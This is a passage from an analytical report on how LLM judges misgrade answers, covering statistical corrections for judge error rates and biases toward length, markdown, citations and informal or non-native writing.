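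Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. Human raters accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, but the judge accepted only 62.1%, partly because it failed some that were correct but not specific enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer-checking, reports that the maths reward model AceMath-7B-RM passed 2.0% of wrong responses but failed 39.2% of correct ones. The review also cites an LLM judge that had 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false fails on MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

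The table puts these error rates into the pass-rate formula for two imaginary systems, one 60% accurate and the other 90% accurate.

| Judge | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Pass rate of the 60% system | Pass rate of the 90% system | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-R1, charts | 98.1% | 9.4% | 95.1% | 97.4% | 2.3 |
| The example above | 96.0% | 25.0% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 83.8% | 53.5% | 68.9% | 80.1% | 11.2 |
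| LLM judge, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 66.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 15.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, maths | 60.8% | 98.0% | 37.3% | 54.9% | 17.6 |
| Legal judge with official answers | 85.0% | 96.8% | 52.3% | 76.8% | 24.5 |

AceMath-7B-RM gets both pass rates badly wrong, yet it separates the two systems better than most of the other judges. A harsh judge can be more useful for ranking systems than one whose pass rates look about right. The tasks differ, though, so the table is not a ranking of the judges.

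Newer judges with a reference answer do much better. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten recent models checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions. When given the correct answer, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is somewhat circular, because where at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

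The direction of the remaining errors varied with the prompt and the judge. False passes made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt, but only 52.4% with a long, detailed one. On items where all but a few set-ups gave the same verdict, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail. Gemini may have been lenient partly because another Gemini model wrote the answers. An evaluator can't assume that a new judge is lenient, or that it will stay lenient when the prompt changes.

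### Correcting the pass rate

If we know $q_0$ and $q_1$, we can run the formula backwards. Subtracting $1 - q_0$ from the pass rate and dividing by J gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, the correction turns a pass rate of 87.6% into (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 60%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges. Lee and colleagues estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The correction requires a judge that is better than random, because otherwise J is zero or negative.

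A test of the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so the corrected figures can't separate models with similar win rates.

The interval is wide mostly because the correction divides by J. When J is 0.21, this multiplies any error in the pass rate by about 4.8. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from the system that is 60% accurate. Chance alone gives the pass rate a 95% margin of about ±2 points, which the correction widens to ±9.7. Human graders could get the same precision by grading about 97 of the answers.

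And that assumes we know $q_0$ and $q_1$ exactly. Lee and colleagues' variance formula adds the uncertainty from calibration:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the margin in the example grows to about ±22 points. If people instead graded 200 of the system's answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be ±6.8 points, so for a single system, using this judge is worse than not using it.

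Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to beat one made by applying the same human labels directly to the system's answers. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the system is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

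The formula also doesn't keep the corrected accuracy within range. The result is above 100% whenever the pass rate is higher than $q_1$. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values were above 100%, though the formula was applied unusually, to the judges' own accuracies at picking the better of two answers rather than to pass rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative that builds the judge's error rates into the estimation itself.

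### When the error rates differ between systems

Calibration seems more worthwhile if one calibration set can be used for many systems. This only works if the judge has the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ for all of them.

Small differences in the judge's error rates between systems can make the correction badly wrong. Suppose two systems are both 90% accurate, but the judge passes 96% of the correct answers from the first and 93% from the second, perhaps because the second writes more tersely. The pass rates are 93.9% and 91.2%. If we correct both with the first system's error rates, we get accuracies of 90% and 77%, so a three-point difference in $q_1$ creates a false 13-point gap in accuracy.

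This is a serious problem if judges respond to surface conformity. A system whose wrong answers are unusually polished could have a lower $q_0$ than other systems, and a shared correction would leave its pass rate too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style might break their assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judge error rates separately for two systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions. The judge saw each system's reasoning with the final answer removed and had to say whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, the judge Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because a model can pick the right option after poor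 reasoning.

Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw pass rates from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both systems' pass rates with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4, which excluded the true difference. Correcting each system's pass rate with the judge's error rates on its own answers avoided confidently ranking Gemma lower, but the interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to show which system was more accurate.

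A method called prediction-powered inference did better. It starts from the pass rate that human graders gave a sample of the system's own answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test and on that sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero, and the estimate approaches the human pass rate. On the biology questions, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

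We can sometimes detect the problem in advance by comparing the judge's J for each system. This works in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. But in maths, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when the two were practically tied.

### Votes, vetoes and regression

Pooling several judges is another way to deal with leniency. Jain and colleagues compared three methods on the programming feedback, measuring how far each method's estimate of the share of valid comments was from the experts' figure.

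Under majority voting, a comment passed if at least 8 of the 14 judges accepted it. The largest error across the six labelled systems was 14.8 points, not much better than the worst single judge's 17.6. Messy data caused most of this error. The judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time, for instance because they misquoted the comment, and a missing vote counted against passing. After the team repaired the data it could, the error fell to 4.8 points. The majority still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, since voting can't remove mistakes that most of the judges share.

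With a minority veto, four rejections were enough to fail a comment. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing verdicts hardly affected the results because they did not count as rejections.

The veto probably wouldn't do this well elsewhere, because its false passes and false fails cancel out only when a system is about 94% accurate. Five of the six systems were between 92.8% and 95.4%. At the same error rates, a system that was right 60% of the time would get a pass rate of about 85%. The team also needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

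The regression method applies the pass-rate formula to all 14 systems and 14 judges at once. This gives 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: an accuracy for each system and a $q_1$ and $q_0$ for each judge. An optimiser looks for values that reproduce the pass rates while staying close to the human labels. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the same pass rate can come from either a good system under an accurate judge or a mediocre system under a lenient one. With labels for one system, the method matched the best vote, and with labels for five, its error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points.

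That last figure is an average over the six possible choices of the left-out system, so it isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is a worst case. But Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled systems, even the worst choice of labels beat the best vote.

The six systems were so similar that, without any judge, you could guess that each one matched the average of the other five and miss by only 2.3 points on average. The regression halves that error, which is a real but modest gain for a method that uses 14 judges and five fully labelled systems. It also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every system. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it failed in Fiedler's biology test.

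### How much human labelling a judge can save

All of these methods need some human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how many a judge can save at best. They considered every method that combines a limited number of human labels with any number of judge verdicts and gives the right result on average, without assuming that the judge's error rates carry over from other systems. The judge multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

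$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers are. In that case 100 human labels plus unlimited judging are worth at most 200 human labels, so the judge can save half of the labelling and no more.

Suppose a system gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and a judge fails all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. This judge is correct 90% of the time, yet half of its fails are false alarms. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the multiplier is 1.8. The lenient judge with $q_1 = 0.96$ and $q_0 = 0.25$ is correct almost as often, 88.9% of the time, but its multiplier is only 1.07, so adding its verdicts to 100 human labels would be equivalent to having 107 human labels.

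Real judges also mostly stayed under the limit of 2. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's multiplier was below 2 for all six models, even the weak ones. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the answer key, and the multiplier passed 2 only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts alone raised the multiplier, but not above 2 when the judge was no stronger than the model it was judging.

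The limit is looser when the judge is better at grading than the system is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could in principle multiply the labels by four. Grading can also be much easier than answering, as it was when Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges the correct answers. The limit matters most for open-ended work by the newest models, where there is no trusted answer to compare with and the judge may be no more capable than the system it grades.

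## Length, lists, citations and other surface cues

The surface features that sway a judge, and how strongly they do so, partly determine whether a correction for its errors carries over from one system to another. Researchers usually measure these effects with invariance tests, which vary an answer's layout, length or superficial additions while keeping its substance the same, then check whether the judgment changes.

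### Features that people don't reward

Most bias studies begin with a list of suspected biases, such as length or position, and test each one. The HuB-J method in *Auditing the Judge*, by a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead collects cases where people and a judge prefer different answers and looks for features that could explain the difference. It then takes cases where people and the judge agree, edits the input to introduce one of those features, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. *BiasScope* (2026) also automates the search for unknown biases, but does so by having a second model plant basic biases in a dataset.

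According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the HuB-J team drew on 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which people unanimously disagreed with the judge. Five features of presentation came out of the comparison, with these average reversal rates:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Implementation focus | 19.6% |
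| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article's subheading gives 28.6% as the average of all five features, but that average would be 16.0%, so 28.6% must be the figure for lists. GPT-4o was more sensitive to lists than most models, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts.

The judge was right to reverse its preference if the rewritten answer became more useful. Turning a paragraph into a comprehensive list can easily add points the paragraph lacked, and "implementation focus" sounds like a change in an answer's content as well as its appearance.

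Some reversals are also noise. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent five judges from 2026 the same prompts twice. The judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on everyday questions. A reversal rate of 8% for jargon or narrative may therefore mean very little, while the 28.6% rate for lists is well above that range.

### Markdown against plain prose

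In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran a cleaner test of formatting. A language model wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Both versions had the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. The judge saw each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so +1 means the judge always chose markdown and 0 means no overall preference.

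| Judge | All topics | Maths and reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

If there are no ties, a judge with a score of +0.76 chooses markdown over prose 88% of the time, even though both answers say the same thing. GPT-4o had almost no preference overall, although it favored prose for creative writing.

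The differences between topics suggest that the judges may have been rewarding readability rather than the formatting itself, since headings and lists make a calculation easier to follow but do little for a short story. Soumik checked this by showing 30 of the pairs to two people, who chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

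This check is tiny, and one of the two readers, Soumik, knew what the study was about. With 30 pairs, chance could explain the gap between 57% and 73%, but not the gap between 57% and 97%. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Whether the same content reads better as a list or as prose seems to be largely a matter of taste, and some judges gave nearly the same answer every time.

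*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same uniformity in fiction. People preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, over the alternatives 55.2% of the time, while the LLM judge chose them 98.3% of the time. Part of the judge's preference seems to come from style, because it gave stories with shorter sentences higher marks on most dimensions. The correlation between sentence length and the engagement mark was −0.70 across 120 stories, but this doesn't show whether the judge rewarded short sentences or the more engaging stories happened to have them.

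These figures may not describe current models, because Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges from 2026, but their tests didn't include markdown.

### The CALM catalogue

The tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran come from CALM, a collection of twelve judge biases that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced. Three of the twelve concern the judge's own reasoning or its own answers. The other nine each change one thing in a pairwise comparison:

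| Bias | Change to the input | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The answers swap places | No |
| Verbosity | One answer gets padding | No |
| Authority | One answer gets an invented book, link or quotation | No |
| Bandwagon | A note claims that most people prefer one answer | No |
| Compassion fade | Model names replace the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" | No |
| Sentiment | One answer becomes cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | No |
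| Distraction | A note adds an irrelevant fact about one assistant | No |
| Diversity | A note gives one assistant a social identity, such as refugee | No |
| Fallacy oversight | The better answer gets broken reasoning | Yes |

Lukassen and colleagues corrected for noise by subtracting the share of verdicts that change when the judge gets the same prompt again. If a cue changes 16 verdicts out of 100 and a repeat changes 10, the excess is 6 percentage points. They called a result a bias only if the low end of the excess's 95% interval was above 5 points.

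Lukassen and colleagues also fixed a flaw in CALM's design by adding versions with padding and invented citations on the better answer. CALM had put padding only on worse answers. This exposes a judge that likes padding, but a judge that punishes it would have looked unbiased, or even unusually accurate, because that bias causes mistakes only when the better answer is padded.

With these additions, none of the five 2026 judges had a bias in the position, bandwagon or compassion fade tests. But all five switched away from the better answer too often once it was padded, and they still reacted to emotional rewrites and to invented citations on the better answer. Averaged over the tests, the excess was between 8.6 and 11.3 for the 2026 judges, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On this measure, two years of progress since GPT-4o did more to change which cues affect judges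 than to reduce the cues' total effect.

Some of these apparent biases may be good judgement. In the padding and sentiment tests, both answers were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding makes an answer less clear, so a judge that then prefers the other answer may be right. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's preference and others changed almost none, which suggests that certain rewrites also made the answer worse.

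The two studies found very different levels of position bias, even for the same model. Soumik measured a bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges, including GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed far more verdicts in the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with excesses of 37 and 21. The results probably differ because Soumik showed the judge two identical answers, which it can recognise and call a tie. His score also subtracts preferences for the second answer from preferences for the first, so a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others would score close to zero.

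The order of the responses did matter on Soumik's real data. When he ran each MT-Bench comparison in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54 out of 400, so about a tenth of its verdicts changed with the order or by chance.

### Why studies disagree about length

Researchers have used at least three kinds of "longer answer", and they aren't equivalent. Suppose Benjamin, from the earlier bookshop problem, asks what his books cost, and a chatbot answers $280. **Padding** adds words without information, such as a sentence about the importance of budgeting. **Expansion** elaborates on what is already there, for instance by explaining that a total is the sum of its parts. **Natural length differences** arise when two chatbots answer independently. One might also show the three subtotals, which Benjamin can use to check the total.

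Padding is the easiest surface cue to control, and weaker judges handle it worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used one fixed string of harmless text as padding and reports a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding, while the 2026 judges penalize it.

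A good judge can recognise a fixed string as filler. For subtler padding, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases without altering the meaning. This is hard to do reliably, as the abandoned length edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* showed.

Soumik tested expansion with 50 pairs of answers, in which the shorter version averaged 64 words and the expanded version 178. The expanded version was supposed to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. He also made 25 pairs by cutting a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so that the longer version was more complete.

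| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer, plain prompt | Same, with rubric, reasoning and both orders | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Strictly speaking, the expansion column measures preference for the longer answer, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the supposed expansion was shorter than the original.

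Soumik's conclusion that Claude prefers concise answers is too strong. With 50 pairs, chance alone can move the score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no preference. But the gap between Claude and Llama is large enough to take seriously, and so is the effect of the prompt. GPT-4o went from neutral to a fairly strong preference for long answers when it had to reason and fill in a five-part rubric. The rubric included completeness, and a judge that has to score completeness may well give more credit to an answer that looks thorough.

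All five judges did well on the cut answers, which shows that they can reward completeness, but a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also have got a perfect score. The test is informative only alongside the expansion test. Claude and GPT-4o preferred the complete answer to the cut one and, with the plain prompt, had no clear preference for the expanded one, which is the result we would want.

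In practice, judges compare answers that differ naturally in length. These differences are the hardest to interpret because longer answers also differ in many other ways. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used regression to separate length from some of those other differences. It compared people's preferences with those of four judges on scientific questions, where every answer cited sources. In its larger dataset, SciArena, 102 researchers voted on 12,249 comparisons. Length had no reliable effect on their votes, but the Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers.

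The smaller dataset, ResearchQA, gave the opposite result for people. When one answer was longer than the other by an extra standard deviation, people were 21.4 percentage points more likely to choose it. The increase was 9.1 points for the Llama judge, 11.2 for Gemma and 5.9 for Qwen. Hou and colleagues still describe the judges as biased toward longer responses, but here length affected the judges' choices only about half as much as it affected those of the PhD-level annotators, or less. ResearchQA had just 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two chatbots, so the human figure may be specific to that pair. Whether a judge overrates length depends on what people want from the answers being compared.

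Whether judges pick longer or shorter answers also varies by task. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* reports that, on the company's own benchmark, the answers judges picked were shorter on average than the rejected ones in 17 of 22 tasks and longer in five. For newsletter copy, the chosen answers averaged 627 tokens and the rejected ones 1,368. For one kind of document analysis, the figures were 6,009 and 3,480. This is a company's account of its own product, and its comparison doesn't control for quality, so the shorter newsletters may have been better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that judges always prefer long answers.

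Finally, studies measure the effect of length differently, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. GPT-4o's score of −0.04 in Soumik's test suggests that length hardly affects its verdicts, while EconoTimes reports that GPT-4o reversed 36.6% of its verdicts in the HuB-J study when the length of an answer changed. HuB-J counts every reversal in either direction, but in Soumik's score, preferences for long and short answers cancel out. The HuB-J edits may also have added or removed useful content.

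A practical way to test whether extra text makes a response more complete is to delete it and check whether the user loses anything they needed. Benjamin loses nothing he needed if the remark about budgeting is deleted. If he had asked how much he spent on each kind of book, deleting the three subtotals would remove the answer. Whether text is needed depends on the question, so word count can't show whether a longer response is more complete.

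Reports and other long documents are harder to judge. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark LongJudgeBench, note that most tests of judges use short outputs, whereas long documents often place more complex demands on a judge than their length alone would suggest. A test that pads one paragraph of a chatbot's reply is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat a repetitive 20-page report.

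### Citations, experts and majorities

A citation can make a false claim look researched. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes an example about what happens if a phone is left on its charger after it reaches 100%. The correct answer is that nothing much happens. The wrong answer is that the phone dies, a finding it attributes to an invented 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." If a judge picks the wrong answer, the citation may well be the reason.

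CALM describes authority bias as trust in such references, but the newest tests show the reverse. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary LLM judges and typed decision models. The typed decision models, most of them fine-tuned LLMs, return a probability for each answer instead of writing text, and they cost far less to run. A typical one picked the better answer 66% of the time. That rate rose to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had one, so the model tended to pick whichever answer lacked the citation. Ordinary LLM judges from 2026 also picked better answers less often when those answers had invented citations.

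Judges can reasonably distrust fake references, and Lukassen and colleagues admit that some of their fake ones were implausible. The study by Hou and colleagues is more informative about whether judges also distrust real references, because chatbots wrote its answers from retrieved papers.

On SciArena, people liked answers with a variety of sources but not a large number of citations. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The four judges favoured variety more strongly, with gains of 5.2 to 7.5 points, but disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork, which was trained specifically for judging, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, while Gemma and Qwen had no reliable preference.

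The people could open the cited papers, but the model judges were given only the text. On ResearchQA, people also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list. The model judges didn't show this effect, although a careful reading of the answer would have revealed the mismatches.

Hou and colleagues then corrupted only the reference lists. Shuffling the words in each title or changing the publication years made all four judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the answer, so the content of the references does affect their choices to some extent. But incorrect past years had a larger effect than future years, even though a paper can't have been published in the future. Perhaps the models misjudge today's date because their training data ends well before people use them. Swapping the web links between references, which makes every link wrong,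 had much less effect (2 to 4 points), but a judge that can't open links is unlikely to detect this change.

Labels on the answers can also act as cues to authority. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges most favored answers labeled "expert", followed by those labeled "human", those labeled "LLM", and those of unknown origin. The effect was strongest on a dataset of creative writing, where swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 22% of Gemini's. Evaluators can easily avoid this effect by leaving the labels out, but if a chatbot writes in its answer that experts agree with it, they can't delete that claim without changing the answer.

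Claims about what most people believe now sway ordinary judges much less than they used to. Lukassen and colleagues added the sentence "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better", or a version with a smaller majority, when B was the worse answer. This produced no bias by their definition in any 2026 judge. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 in 100. Converting the text-writing model into a decision model brought the problem back, and the study doesn't show why. Writing an explanation might protect the ordinary judge, or the fine-tuning might make the decision models more susceptible.

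Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as LLMs, so an LLM judge's agreement with human votes may hide these biases.

### What debiasing gained

The simplest remedy, telling the judge to ignore the cue, has little effect. Every prompt in the Lukassen study told the judge to disregard order, length and the assistants' names, yet all eight typed decision models still had a position bias. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against favoring length, each of their four judges gave the same verdict as before at least 97% of the time.

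Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt. The others included judging each pair in both orders, pooling several runs or several models, supplying a rubric or a reference answer, and making the judge reason step by step. The best strategy on MT-Bench combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging in both orders. It raised agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

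With this strategy, the judges agreed with people more often, but their preference for markdown barely changed. Claude's score went from 0.68 to 0.73, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.74, and Llama's from 0.40 to 0.35.

Ties probably explain part of the improvement. People had called 97 of the 400 comparisons a tie, so a judge that always picks a winner can't agree with them more than 76% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 17 ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined strategy, which counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. But Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50 as its agreement rose, so it must have got better at picking winners.

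GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% when it judged each pair in both orders on LLMBar, a set of comparisons where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Soumik attributes the drop to ties that replaced correct verdicts, and recommends against swapping the order on such data. But if a judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, its correct verdict was partly luck, so the lower figure may be a fairer description of what GPT-4o can do.

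Step-by-step reasoning is the more promising method. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0% and cut its markdown bias score from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large. Soumik also suggests putting all answers into the same format before judging, which makes sense unless the format is part of the task.

Another approach is to have a second model check the first one's reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models in *Chain-of-Models* and found that the best checker depends on the bias. GPT-4o was the best at catching the effects of authority, majorities and distractions, while GLM-5 was better at catching sycophancy. A model's own resistance to a bias didn't predict how well it caught that bias in other models. An evaluator would therefore need to know which bias to expect before choosing a checker.

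### Adjusting for length and style afterwards

We can use statistics to remove the effect of length from a judge's verdicts without changing the judge. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a version of the AlpacaEval chatbot benchmark, does this for an LLM judge. The Arena leaderboard's style control does the same for human votes, and adjusts for formatting as well as length.

The basic model gives each chatbot a strength $\beta$ and adds a term for the surface difference:

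$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\Delta z)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in standard deviations, and $\gamma$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 50\%$. A program estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together from thousands of comparisons, and the leaderboard ranks the chatbots by $\beta$ alone.

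Take two equally good chatbots, with $\gamma = 0.25$ and answers from A that are two standard deviations longer. A's chance of winning is

$$\sigma(0 + 0.25 \times 2) = \sigma(0.5) \approx 62\%$$

A ranking by win rate would put A clearly ahead, while the adjusted ranking correctly rates them equal. The adjustment can also reverse the order. If B were better by 0.3, A would still win $\sigma(0.2) \approx 55\%$ of comparisons, but with the length term removed, B would win $\sigma(0.3) \approx 57\%$.

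All of this depends on the estimate of $\gamma$, and the verdicts alone may not pin it down. Suppose that A's answers are always exactly two standard deviations longer than B's, and A wins 62% of the time. The data then fix only the sum

$$(\beta_A - \beta_B) + 2\gamma = 0.5$$

Two equal chatbots and $\gamma = 0.25$ fit this perfectly, but so do a chatbot A that is better by 0.5 and a judge unaffected by length. The program can distinguish these explanations only if the difference in length varies across comparisons, and only by assuming that length has the same effect in all of them. Fronset's benchmark suggests that this is a poor assumption, since judges chose longer answers in some tasks and shorter ones in others.

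The more serious difficulty is that useful content also makes answers longer. Suppose A is a medical chatbot that lists the symptoms that should send a patient to hospital, and B leaves them out. A's answers are longer as a result, and the judge is right to prefer them. If longer answers generally win because they are more complete, the estimated $\gamma$ will include the value of that completeness, and the adjustment will subtract it from A's score along with any credit for mere length. In the example above, A would drop from a deserved 62% to 50%, and its developers would see no gain in its score from the extra warnings.

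One compromise is to remove only the part of the length effect that people don't share. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 for the judge and 0.10 for people, we subtract $0.15 \times 2 = 0.3$ instead of 0.5, and A keeps a win rate of 55%. But this needs a trustworthy estimate of $\gamma$ for people, and in the citation study people showed a large preference for length in one dataset and none in the other. It also treats people's preference for long answers as legitimate, even when they haven't read to the end.

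Including a measure of content in the same regression helps separate the effect of length from that of content. Hou and colleagues estimated how much of each answer had no counterpart in the other. On SciArena, people favored answers with more unique content and had no clear preference for length itself. However, this kind of measure doesn't distinguish true content from false, so a fabricated side effect would count as much as a real one.

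*Auditing the Judge* avoids some of these problems by estimating the strength of each bias from controlled modifications, so the estimate depends less on which chatbots happen to write long answers. EconoTimes reports that the resulting correction, which does not require retraining the judge, fixed about 31.8% of the preference shifts the biases caused. Roughly two thirds remained, and the method still relies on rewrites that change the surface but not the substance.

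## Informal writing, non-native writing and prose like the judge's own

If LLM judges respond to register (the level and kind of language), they will mark some people down for how they write. A student writing in a second language can't change their English as easily as a chatbot can change its layout on request. In the HuB-J study, a more professional tone reversed 15% of verdicts, which hints that judges do respond to register.

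### Correct answers in slang and broken English

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models grade an answer the same when its wording changes but its content does not. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar and spelling mistakes, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In one algebra answer, the working is the same in every version, but the slang version reads "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" and the non-native version has "2x is becoming 8".

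Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the originals and the 180 rewrites from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language. On essays, they did so anyway:

| Rewrite of the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

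Llama's penalty for slang varied little between essays. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so Llama took roughly two points off almost every essay. This looks more like a fixed deduction for informal register than a response to how the slang affected each argument.

In maths and programming, the rewrites made almost no difference to the marks. Only one of the 12 results was statistically reliable, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing when Qwen graded maths. This is limited evidence that the judges are fair, because neither showed that it could grade the maths. Both gave near-perfect marks to most of the maths answers, and their marks had no correlation with the human ones. The test also included no wrong answers, so a judge that passed every answer would have shown no bias.

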